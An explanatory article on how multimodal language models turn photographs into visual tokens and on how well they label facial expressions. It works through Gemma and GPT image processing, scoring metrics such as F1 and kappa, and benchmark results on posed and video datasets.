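# How Multimodal Language Models Process Images and What They Perceive in Faces

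## What the models are and what a face can show

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that accepts images as well as text and usually answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on VLMs. People give them photographs of receipts, rashes, road signs and other people. When a photograph includes a face, users can ask what the expression is, where the person is looking, how old they seem, who they are or how they feel. The answer is usually fluent, but its quality depends a great deal on which question the user asked and what a researcher would accept as the right answer.

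### Language models with and without images

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token. A token is the unit the network works on. In text, it is a word or part of one, so "unsmiling" might be split into "un", "smil" and "ing". Software gives each token a number from a fixed vocabulary, and the network converts that number into a vector, a long list of numbers it can calculate with. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the network further so that it produces an answer to the user and not just a plausible continuation.

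A text-only model accepts only text tokens as input. It may have been trained on thousands of novels and psychology textbooks, and it can explain in detail what a forced smile looks like, but it cannot process a photograph of one. If a user types "my sister is smiling but her eyes look tired", the model works from the user's impression of the sister. Information from her face reaches the model only if a person or another program first turns it into words or numbers.

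A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text. One part of the system cuts the image into small squares and converts them into vectors that the language model can process, called visual tokens. In most designs, these are in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question. Research papers often call such a system a multimodal large language model.

Laboratories had working VLMs, such as DeepMind's Flamingo (2022), before wide public use began in the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4V. This version of GPT-4 lets users instruct it to analyse images they supply, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023). Google announced the first Gemini on 6 December 2023, and stressed in *Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model* (2023) that it had built the model from the start to combine text, images, audio, video and code. GPT-4o followed in 2024. OpenAI's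 *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network, trained end to end, that takes any mixture of text, audio, images and video.

The models current in December 2026 all accept images, but their other inputs differ. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files and answers in text. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of its stronger successor, Carbon, on 10 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out a week later. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists text and images as its only inputs, which is consistent with the specification of the preceding model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's leading public model reads detailed images and PDFs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Someone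 who wants a model that doesn't accept video to judge the faces in a filmed conversation has to cut the film into still frames first, which loses the sound of the voices.

Models also change faster than researchers can test them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. A careful study of face perception can easily take longer than the gap between two of those dates, so a published result will often describe a model that its developer has since replaced.

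### Six questions about one smile

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at her own retirement party. The corners of her mouth are raised, her cheeks are bunched under her eyes, her head is tilted to one side and she is looking past the camera. A user could ask a model at least six questions about this face, and each would take different evidence to settle.

Muscle movement is the most concrete thing the woman's face shows. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen devised the Facial Action Coding System, which describes a facial movement as a combination of action units, each a visible change produced by one or a few muscles. The woman's raised lip corners are action unit 12, and her raised cheeks are action unit 6. A trained coder can use the manual to decide whether both are present, and a second coder can check that decision, without either judging her mood.

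The directions of a person's gaze and head are geometric properties. Researchers can get a firm answer by asking people to look at a marker in a known position before taking the photo. A party snapshot has no such marker, so a viewer can only estimate the angle.

Features that stay the same from one moment to the next, such as age, can have two right answers. A person's actual age is the one on their birth certificate, and their apparent age is the average guess of a group of strangers. A model could match the strangers' average almost perfectly and still be ten years off the actual age, so anyone testing a model on age has to state which of the two they are using.

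There is one right answer to who she is, but the picture does not contain it. Connecting a name to a face requires an outside record, such as a caption, a passport or another photograph that is already labelled. A model can supply the name only if its training data or the prompt included such a record.

The remaining two questions are about emotion, and people often confuse them. The first is what emotion other people see in the woman's face. If twenty strangers looked at the photograph, perhaps sixteen would call her happy, three embarrassed and one sad. Perceived emotion consists of these judgments, so when the strangers disagree, the correct answer is how their answers are divided. The second question is what the woman felt when the photograph was taken. She may have been delighted, or she may have been worried and smiling because the photographer told her to. She is the best witness to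 what she felt, though she can be wrong. Psychologists dispute how much a face reveals about feeling at all.

A displayed expression is the visible arrangement or movement of the face, perceived emotion is what an observer reads into it, and felt emotion is what the person experiences. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a review of 167 primary studies, mainly distinguishes between what a face displays and the state behind it, which nobody can observe directly. It gives examples of such states, such as felt emotion, pain, depression and engagement, and notes that attempts to infer them typically combine the face with other signals and with context.

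Their distinction groups displayed and perceived emotion together, and the two are hard to separate in the datasets. As Georgiou and colleagues point out, annotators in the major benchmarks assign labels based on displayed behaviour. A dataset that labels the retirement photograph "happiness" therefore records how some annotators judged the woman's face. A model that also answers "happiness" has agreed with the annotators, but nobody has asked the woman how she felt. Everyday phrasing hides this, because a user who types "how does she feel?" will probably get back "she looks happy", which only describes her appearance.

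### Posed and in-the-wild photographs

The source of the pictures also affects results. For posed images, a researcher asks volunteers or actors to look frightened, disgusted or pleased, usually facing the camera in even light. The instruction often serves as the label, so a picture of someone who was asked to look frightened is labeled "fear". In-the-wild images come from the web, films or daily life, and annotators label them afterwards.

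Georgiou and colleagues give several reasons why in-the-wild faces are harder for software. Heads turn far from the camera, and hair, glasses, masks and hands cover parts of the face. The light may be uneven, or the picture blurred or small. The same emotion looks different across individuals, cultures and ages, and some emotions, especially fear and surprise, can look alike. The labels are also less reliable, since annotators disagree about ambiguous faces, and neutral and happy faces far outnumber the rest in the datasets.

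"In the wild" describes only how a picture was collected, and the feeling it shows may not be genuine. For example, a film still counts as in-the-wild even though the actor is performing.

### How a test works and how to read its score

In a basic test, a researcher gives the model an image and a list of labels, asks it to choose one, and compares its choice with the label people assigned beforehand. The labels are very often the basic emotions that Ekman and Friesen proposed (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust), commonly with "neutral" added. The test is zero-shot if the model has had no training or worked examples for the task. In some tests, the model gives numbers instead of labels, most often for valence (how pleasant the emotion seems) and arousal (how agitated or calm it seems).

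There are several ways to score the replies, and they can give quite different impressions of the same model. Here is an invented test with 100 photographs and three labels. The rows show the human answers and the columns show the model's replies.

| Human label | Model: happy | Model: neutral | Model: fear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 54 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Neutral | 6 | 22 | 2 | 30 |
| Fear | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
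| Total | 62 | 32 | 6 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of replies that match the human label. The matches lie on the diagonal and add up to 54 + 22 + 4 = 80, so accuracy is 80 per cent.

That figure is hard to interpret without a chance level, the score a procedure would reach without using the image. Picking a label at random would be right about 33 per cent of the time with three labels and about 14 per cent with seven. When one label is much more common than the others, always choosing it scores higher than picking at random, so it is a better baseline. A program that answered "happy" for every photograph here would score 60 per cent. The model beats that by 20 points, compared with 47 points over random picking.

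Accuracy also hides what happens to rare labels. The F1 score deals with one label at a time and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "fear" replies that were correct, 4 out of 6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the fearful faces that the model found, 4 out of 10, or 0.40. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.50

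The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a high F1 by answering "fear" for every face (perfect recall, very low precision) or by answering it only once, correctly. The same calculation gives 0.89 for "happy" and 0.71 for "neutral". To report a single number, a study may use the plain average of the three scores, called macro-F1, which is 0.70. It may instead weight each label by its number of photographs, which gives 0.79 because the happy faces again count most. Both are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "F1" in a summary cannot tell which average was used.

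F1 matters even more for action units, where the task is usually to decide whether a movement is present. If a unit appears in 5 images out of 100, a program that always answers "absent" is 95 per cent accurate but has an F1 of zero for that unit.

Kappa approaches the problem of chance in another way. It measures how far two raters agree beyond what their habits alone would produce. In the example the human label is "happy" for 60 per cent of the photographs and the model's reply is "happy" for 62 per cent, so if the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other they would still coincide on "happy" in 0.60 × 0.62 = 0.372 of cases. Adding the matching products for "neutral" (0.30 × 0.32 = 0.096) and "fear" (0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006) gives an expected agreement of 0.474. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the model covered:

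kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.474) / (1 − 0.474) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than chance would predict. The program that always replies "happy" gets exactly 0, even though it is 60 per cent accurate. This is unweighted kappa, which treats all mismatches equally, so mistaking fear for happiness counts as much as mistaking fear for a neutral face. Weighted forms penalise distant errors more heavily, which makes sense when the labels have an order, as ratings of intensity do.

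The kappa formula works the same way for human and machine raters. A researcher can therefore also compute kappa between two human annotators and see whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another.

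## How an image enters a language model

Most current vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. The projector converts those into vectors the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with the user's text and writes an answer.

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers arrived at this design. Earlier models such as CLIP encode images and sentences separately and compare the results. This was enough to search or classify images but allowed little interaction between the details of an image and those of a sentence. Others, such as ViLBERT and UNITER, combined image regions with words inside the network, but researchers typically trained them on moderate amounts of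 data. Once large language models existed, it made more sense to connect a working image encoder to a working language model.

Three formulas summarise the process:

V = f(x)

Z = P(V)

p(y | Z, T) = p(y₁ | Z, T) × p(y₂ | Z, T, y₁) × p(y₃ | Z, T, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the image, f is the encoder and V is the list of vectors it produces. P is the projector and Z is the list of visual tokens. T is the user's text tokens and y is the answer. *LRCP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the last step as a product of probabilities, one for each token in the answer, since each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it. If a model gives "She" a probability of 0.5, then "looks" 0.8 and then "happy" 0.7, the probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28.

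The photograph appears in the last formula only as Z. If Z lacks a detail of a face, the language model may still mention that detail, but only as a guess from the rest of the picture and the wording of the question.

### One photograph in Gemma 3

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and explains how it built them, so anyone can trace how one processes an image. This section uses Gemma 3, which is no longer the newest but has the simplest arithmetic. The example is the photograph of the woman at her retirement party, which we will assume came from a phone and is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with her face about 500 pixels across.

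Software first resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels, the only size Gemma 3's encoder accepts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Her face is now 112 pixels wide. It is also too narrow for its height, because the software squeezed a 4:3 picture into a square.

The software then cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports the same number of vectors per image for this encoder. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The woman's face is eight patches wide.

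The encoder multiplies each patch's numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from every other patch to each patch's vector, weighted by relevance scores that the network computes. At first, the vector for a patch at the corner of the mouth reflects only the patch's position and its skin and lip colours. By the last layer, it can also reflect the bunched cheek above the mouth and the fact that both belong to a face.

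Processing 4,096 vectors would take the language model a lot of computation, so Gemma 3 averages them in blocks of four by four. This leaves a 16 by 16 grid of 256 vectors, each covering 56 by 56 pixels of the resized picture. A face 112 pixels wide is two vectors across if it lines up with the grid and touches three if it doesn't, and the mouth might fit inside one.

The encoder mixes information between patches before the averaging, so a vector can describe what its region contains (raised lip corners, say) and not just its average colour. Even when only two vectors span the width of a face, the model can therefore receive more detail than two simple samples would provide. Pooling still restricts how much detail reaches the model, but the width of the pooled region in pixels doesn't set a hard limit.

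An experiment by Google DeepMind supports this. The researchers trained a small model with encoders that worked at 256, 448 or 896 pixels, and gave the language model 256 visual tokens each time. On DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, the score rose from 31.9 to 45.4 and then to 59.8. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in everyday photographs, it rose from 44.1 to 53.5 and then to 58.0. Since the number of tokens stayed the same, the extra detail must have survived the pooling. The experiment didn't test faces, but print is often much smaller than 56 pixels too.

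The last step is the projector, which in Gemma 3 is a linear projection that turns each pooled vector into one of the length the language model uses for words. Google's *Gemma explained* calls the results "soft tokens". Text tokens get their vectors from a fixed vocabulary, which in Gemma has about 262,000 entries. A visual token has no entry there, so its vector is new for each picture and can fall anywhere between or outside the vectors for known words.

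### How the language model uses the visual tokens

The language model now has a single sequence, with 256 visual tokens followed by the tokens of a question such as "What expression is she showing?" It processes this sequence with attention as well. For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

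weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i can attend to. The attention output for token i is the sum of those tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The vector at the word "expression" can therefore include information from the visual tokens that cover the face.

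Text tokens can draw only on earlier tokens. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* that visual tokens in Gemma 3 can draw on one another in both directions, but not on a question that follows the image. The visual tokens are therefore the same whether the user asks about the woman's eyebrows or the cake. Any selection happens later, when the question and answer tokens draw on the visual tokens. If the question comes before the image, the visual tokens can draw on it inside the language model, but the encoder still processes the image without it.

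The network then predicts the answer token by token from the last vector in the sequence, as it would with plain text. The same network has learned from a vast amount of writing which words tend to go together, and this can affect the answer as much as the picture does. While preparing an object recognition experiment for *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes named an object from its surroundings even after the researchers had covered it with noise, so they had to exclude those images. Balloons and a cake in the retirement photograph could similarly make "happy" a likely answer, whatever the woman's expression.

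### What captions teach the encoder

Developers usually train the encoder before they connect it to a language model, most often on images with captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, established this approach. Neo and colleagues describe it as training an image network and a text network together so that matching pictures and captions get similar vectors. Gemma 3's encoder is a version of SigLIP, which Google trained with a variation of the same method.

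The method is called contrastive training because it works by comparison. The training program takes a batch of pictures with their captions, computes a vector for each, and measures how similar every picture is to every caption. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower the others. CLIP's penalty for picture i is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

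where sᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity between picture i and caption j. CLIP computes the same penalty for each caption against all the pictures and averages the two. SigLIP replaces this contest across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision about each pair.

Suppose the retirement photograph is in a batch with a picture of a dog and one of a bridge, and its caption is "Retirement party at the office". If its scaled similarity is 4 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with the other two, the fraction in brackets is 0.94 and the loss is only 0.07. The encoder could achieve this loss using only the balloons and the cake, so it would have very little left to gain from recording the woman's cheeks.

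Real batches are far larger, and plenty of captions do include "smiling". But few people would caption a photograph "inner eyebrows raised, lips slightly pressed", and few batches will contain two pictures that differ only in that respect. So there is good reason to expect a caption-trained encoder to represent some facial details weakly. This expectation is based on what the training rewards, and any particular detail may still be present. An encoder can keep information that its training doesn't directly reward, because raised eyebrows change the pixels whether or not a caption mentions them.

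Later training can also repair some of the gaps. Google fine-tuned Gemma 3's encoder on data from visual-assistant tasks, then froze it (left it unchanged) while training the language model. InternVL3 is an open model that also produces 256 visual tokens per picture, from 448 by 448 pixels. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* notes that InternVL3's developers adapted its encoder by training it jointly with the language model. With a frozen encoder, the language model can learn to make better use of V, but it cannot recover what the encoder discarded.

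It isn't clear how much freezing the encoder hurts performance in practice. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports essentially no effect on quality, but its training mix covered captioning, reading text, answering questions and locating objects. An encoder could do well at all of these and still be poor at telling a tense smile from a relaxed one.

### Other ways to connect the two parts

Even a simple projector can work. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues froze an image encoder and a language model and trained only a linear map between them, according to Neo and colleagues. The first version of LLaVA, an open model that researchers often use for experiments, also used a linear projector. For LLaVA-1.5, its developers replaced the linear projector with a multilayer perceptron, which is linear layers with a nonlinear function in between, because this gave better results. Both kinds of projector handle each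 vector separately, so LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches become 576 visual tokens, each tied to one place in the image.

A query-based resampler produces the same number of vectors whatever the encoder's resolution. It has a fixed set of learned query vectors, and each one collects information from the entire image through attention. BLIP-2, which Salesforce released in 2023, has 32 queries, so the language model always receives 32 vectors. This saves a lot of computation. The drawback for faces is that the 32 vectors have to describe the whole scene, and how many of them represent a small face in one corner depends on training.

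In a third design, the visual vectors stay separate from the text sequence. DeepMind's Flamingo uses a resampler to reduce each image to 64 vectors. New cross-attention layers, inserted between the layers of a frozen language model, pass information from these vectors to the text tokens. This keeps the text sequence short and leaves the language model's original layers unchanged, but the new layers must be trained.

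Developers can also train one model on images and text together from the start, and they often call the result "natively multimodal". The phrase describes the training data, not the parts of the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) applies it to the whole Gemma 4 family, yet all but one of those models have a separate vision encoder, which Google kept frozen.

The exception is the 12-billion-parameter version, which has no vision encoder. It takes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels, multiplies each by a single matrix, adds the patch's coordinates and passes the result to the language model. The language model's own layers then have to recognise edges, eyes and mouths. The matrix has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million in the encoder of the larger Gemma 4 models.

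Leaving out the encoder seems to lower performance slightly when an image gets many tokens and much more when it gets few. On InfographicVQA, a test of questions about information graphics, the 12-billion-parameter encoder-free model scored 88.4 with a limit of 1,120 tokens per image, and a 26-billion-parameter sibling with an encoder scored 89.3. With a limit of 280 tokens, the scores were 58.7 and 77.8. At that lower limit, even a 4.5-billion-parameter model with an encoder made fewer errors than the encoder-free model on a test of converting documents to text. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) also found the 26-billion-parameter model ahead at about 260 image tokens, by 0.20 nats (a unit of information) on a measure it calls visual information gain. The models also differ in size and training, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference. A plausible explanation is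 that an encoder summarises each region before the language model receives it, which matters most when each token has to cover a large area.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

Much less is public about the models most people use. OpenAI trained GPT-4o end to end as one network, which may or may not contain a distinct vision encoder. OpenAI's current developer guide explains how its software resizes images and counts tokens, but doesn't describe an encoder, projector or training data. Google's *Image understanding* describes Gemini as "multimodal from the ground up", but as Gemma 4 shows, readers can infer little about the architecture from that phrase. Google's *Media resolution* gives token counts for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 but not the patch size or the dimensions of the resized image.

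The token rules are still useful because they show how much of a photograph can reach the model. For GPT-4o, software shrinks the image to fit within 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, then shrinks it again if the shorter side is still above 768. The result counts as 170 tokens for each 512-pixel square needed to cover it, plus 85 for the image as a whole. At the "low" detail setting, every image counts as 85 tokens, whatever its size.

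GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in OpenAI's guide, uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 1,024 by 1,024 image has 1,024 patches. OpenAI bills 1.2 tokens per patch, or 1,229 tokens for that image. The "high" setting allows up to 2,500 patches. The default setting keeps the original dimensions of almost any photograph, and the service rejects an image that needs more than 30,000 patches.

Gemini 4 uses about 1,120 tokens for an image by default. Developers can choose 280, 560 or 2,240 instead, and a frame of video normally gets 70. Gemma 4 has limits of 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120. The overlap suggests that the two families divide images in a similar way, though Google doesn't say so.

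Gemma 4's method is public. It preserves the shape of the picture, and each visual token covers 48 by 48 pixels, because the encoder uses 16-pixel patches and then averages them in blocks of three by three. (The encoder-free version takes the 48-pixel patches directly.) For a limit of N tokens and an image of height H and width W, the software scales both sides by

√(N × 48² / (H × W))

and rounds each down to a multiple of 48. The table applies the published rules to the 4,000 by 3,000 photograph, in which the woman's face is 500 pixels wide.

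| Model and setting | Image after resizing | Tokens | Width of face in pixels | Units across the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 256 | 112 | 2 tokens |
| Gemma 4, limit 70 | 432 × 336 | 63 | 54 | 1.1 tokens |
| Gemma 4, limit 280 | 912 × 672 | 266 | 114 | 2.4 tokens |
| Gemma 4, limit 1,120 | 1,824 × 1,344 | 1,064 | 228 | 4.8 tokens |
| GPT-4o, high | 1,024 × 768 | 765 billed | 128 | not disclosed |
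| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 384 | 231 billed | 64 | 2 patches |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 1,835 × 1,376 | about 3,000 billed | about 229 | about 7 patches |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | 14,100 billed | 500 | about 16 patches |
| Gemini 4, default | not disclosed | about 1,120 | not disclosed | not disclosed |

The same face is 128 pixels wide in GPT-4o and 500 pixels wide in GPT-6 Astra at its default setting. Tests of GPT-4o on faces in large group photographs therefore gave the model much less detail than GPT-6 Astra would receive from the same photographs.

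The number of tokens on a bill can differ from the number of vectors the network processes. OpenAI's multiplier of 1.2 already makes the two differ, and GPT-4o mini is a clearer case. OpenAI charges 2,833 tokens plus 5,667 per square for it, each about 33 times the GPT-4o figure. A smaller model is unlikely to process 33 times as many vectors for the same picture, so the larger count is probably a way to set the price. Bills can also depart from the documented rule. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Incorrect Image Token Calculation Results in Overcharging*, a user of Gemini 2.0 reported a charge of 1,032 tokens for a small image that should have been billed as 258.

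The calculation is very different for a photograph already cropped to the face. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels makes 49 patches in GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't enlarge small images. Gemma 3 enlarges the same crop to 896 by 896 and uses all 256 tokens on the face, though enlarging adds no detail. Someone who wants an opinion on one face in a large scene can easily get more tokens on it from a model with a fixed token limit by cropping the image before uploading it.

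Gemma 3 can do something similar automatically with an optional method called Pan & Scan, which cuts a large or elongated picture into equal crops and encodes each at 896 by 896 pixels. Google DeepMind added it because small objects can disappear and text can become unreadable at the fixed resolution. It raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score on questions about infographics from 59.4 to 76.4, but on TextVQA only from 68.6 to 70.2. If the software cut the retirement photograph into left and right halves and one half contained the whole face, the face would be 224 pixels, or four tokens, wide.

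### How much the extra tokens help

Extra tokens help some tasks much more than others. When Google DeepMind raised the token limit for the largest Gemma 4 model from 280 to 1,120, its score on the infographic questions rose from 82.8 to 92.0. Its score on MMMU Pro, a set of difficult multi-subject questions that involve images, rose only from 75.8 to 76.9. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows a similar split for a SigLIP 2 encoder. Increasing the resolution from 256 to 384 pixels raised the score for reading text from 37.83 to 45.26, while the score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, stayed at about 91.6.

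Many visual tokens are also redundant. Lu and colleagues cut LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens by 89 per cent, from 576 to 64, mainly by keeping those that differ most from the common pattern and merging the rest into them. The model kept 94.7 per cent of its average performance on 11 benchmarks.

Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, took this to an extreme. They trained models with language models of several sizes and between 1 and 576 visual tokens, then fitted a formula for the average error on visual reasoning tests:

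error = (A / N^α) × (B / T^β) + D

N is the number of parameters in the language model, T is the number of tokens it processes, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. The fitted values were α = 0.077 and β = 0.015, so on a logarithmic scale the error falls about five times faster with a larger language model than with more tokens. When the amount of computation was fixed and the system could process the question in advance, the best choice was often a single visual token and the largest language model that the computation limit allowed. For reading text, however, it was best to keep as many tokens as possible.

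None of these tests measured facial expressions, so how many tokens a face needs is a matter of judgement. Recognising a broad grin on a face that fills the frame is probably closer to recognising an object, and a few tokens should be enough. Detecting a slight tightening of the eyelids in a group photograph is more like reading small print, so it probably needs more. A model could lose that kind of detail and still have a high average score on general benchmarks.

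### Where an object's information sits

Because LLaVA-1.5 has public weights, Neo and colleagues could test which of its visual tokens matter. They chose simple photographs containing one small object of a given kind and replaced some of the visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. Then they asked the model to describe the picture, say whether the object was there, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong.

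| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those covering the object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and immediate neighbours | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Those a gradient method ranked most important | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

So most of the information about an object is at or near its own position. The neighbouring tokens matter a great deal, as one would expect if the encoder's attention spreads information beyond an object's outline. Neo and colleagues also tested whether the model instead relies on a few unusual background tokens that seem to hold a summary of the whole image. Replacing them had almost no effect, although there were only about three per picture.

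They then looked at how the visual tokens change inside the language model. A technique called the logit lens takes a vector from an intermediate layer and finds the vocabulary word it would produce if that layer were the last. Visual tokens don't correspond to meaningful words when they leave the projector, but some do in later layers. In pictures with a large object, on average 23.7 per cent of the tokens covering it decoded to the object's name at the best layer, typically around layer 26 of 33. The figure was only 6.5 per cent in a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, but the best layer was again late.

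In one example, a photograph of a child in a go-kart, tokens on the face gave "look" and "gaz", presumably the start of "gaze", as well as "face". Those tokens therefore represented something about looking, but a single picture can't show whether the model had the direction of the gaze right.

To find out when the language model uses this information, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from certain visual tokens to the last position in the sequence, where the answer begins. Blocking the object's tokens and their neighbours in the first ten layers had no effect on performance on 100 open questions. Blocking them in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82 per cent of the original, and in all layers to 67 per cent. Blocking the rest of the image reduced performance most in the early layers, to 88 per cent. The model seems to process the general scene first and the particular object later.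 But it kept two-thirds of its performance even with direct attention from the object blocked in every layer, so much of the information must reach the answer through other tokens or come from the context.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, reached a compatible result with another method and a newer language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors down into a small number of recurring features. Features learned from text described visual tokens poorly in the early layers and better in the later ones. The researchers also found features that became active for questions about position, such as what is to the left of something, and traced them to a small group of attention heads in the middle layers. (An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within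 a layer.)

Both studies examined how LLaVA-type models process objects and positions. It is an open question whether information about a raised eyebrow takes the same path through a model. Outside researchers can't run such experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 without access to their weights.

Information can also be present in the encoder but missing from the answer. Neo and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues that VLMs built on CLIP often classify images less accurately than CLIP alone. The encoder is the same in both cases, so the loss must occur after it, in the projector or the language model. Neo and colleagues suggest one possible cause. In a picture of apples, some background tokens gave numbers that might have been counts of the fruit. These numbers persisted after the researchers replaced the visual tokens at those positions, so they may have come from the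 language model's own processing and not from the image.

The same comparison would help explain a wrong answer about a face. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect raised lip corners directly from the encoder's vectors. If the probe succeeds where the full model fails, the vectors contained the information, and the later stages lost it or gave more weight to something else. Training the projector or the language model might then fix the problem. If the probe also fails, the encoder is the more likely cause, and a better prompt is unlikely to help.

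## How accurately models label expressions in photographs

VLMs do best on posed photographs. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NimStim, a set of posed pictures that psychologists often use. Each model labelled 672 pictures of 43 actors showing eight expressions: happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted, surprised, calm and neutral. The study compared the models' answers with NimStim's own labels.

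GPT-4o matched 86 per cent of the labels, Gemini 84 per cent and Claude 74 per cent, according to *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a summary by the international mental health network eMHIC. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.70. They are only slightly lower than the accuracies because no single expression dominates the set. The figures imply that chance agreement was roughly 15 per cent.

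Overall, GPT-4o and Gemini did about as well as human judges. Both did better than people on surprise, and GPT-4o also did better on calm or neutral faces. Happy faces were the easiest for all three models and fearful ones the hardest. The models mistook fearful faces for surprised ones 36 to 52 per cent of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly with the actor's sex or race.

Matching people on NimStim shows a fairly narrow ability, because the actors perform prototypical expressions. Their frightened faces, for example, look the way most viewers expect fear to look. eMHIC also notes that the set has limited diversity in age and ethnicity, and that a different prompt might have changed the results. Some of the pictures may also have been in the models' training data, since researchers have used NimStim for years, but outsiders can't check this.

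### When the actors start talking

*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 systems on each of four sets of recordings. Five were open VLMs, most of them small. Another five were conventional neural networks with no language model, which take a picture of a face and choose an emotion from a fixed list. The last was FaceReader 10, a commercial program that market researchers and psychologists use.

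Two of the sets contain still pictures. WSEFEP has 210 photographs of 30 Polish actors, which its creators selected for strong, unmixed expressions. The researchers took stills from ADFES of 22 people at the peak of each expression. The other two sets are video. In RAVDESS, 24 professional actors speak in a studio in clips of three to five and a half seconds. In CREMA-D, which has lower picture quality, 91 actors speak 12 set sentences at several levels of emotional intensity. None of the systems analysed movement, so each labelled the frames separately, and its most frequent label became its answer for the clip.

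This table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged within each group from the study's individual results.

| Systems | WSEFEP | ADFES | RAVDESS | CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five VLMs | 61 | 60 | 40 | 34 |
| Five conventional networks | 82 | 85 | 52 | 42 |
| FaceReader 10 | 96 | 99 | 37 | 15 |
| All 11 | 74 | 75 | 45 | 36 |

(The study's abstract puts the fall at roughly 72 per cent to below 30, which doesn't match its own tables.)

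Salas-Cáceres and colleagues conclude that tests on controlled pictures greatly overestimate how well these systems would do in real use. That is probably right, but all four sets show actors performing on request, so the drop from stills to video can't be due to a change from acted to genuine emotion. The more obvious differences are that the actors in the videos are speaking, many of their expressions are weaker, and the clips include frames from before the expression has formed. A mouth that is open to say "ah" can look surprised. A good part of the score on stills may therefore depend on someone having already picked the right moment.

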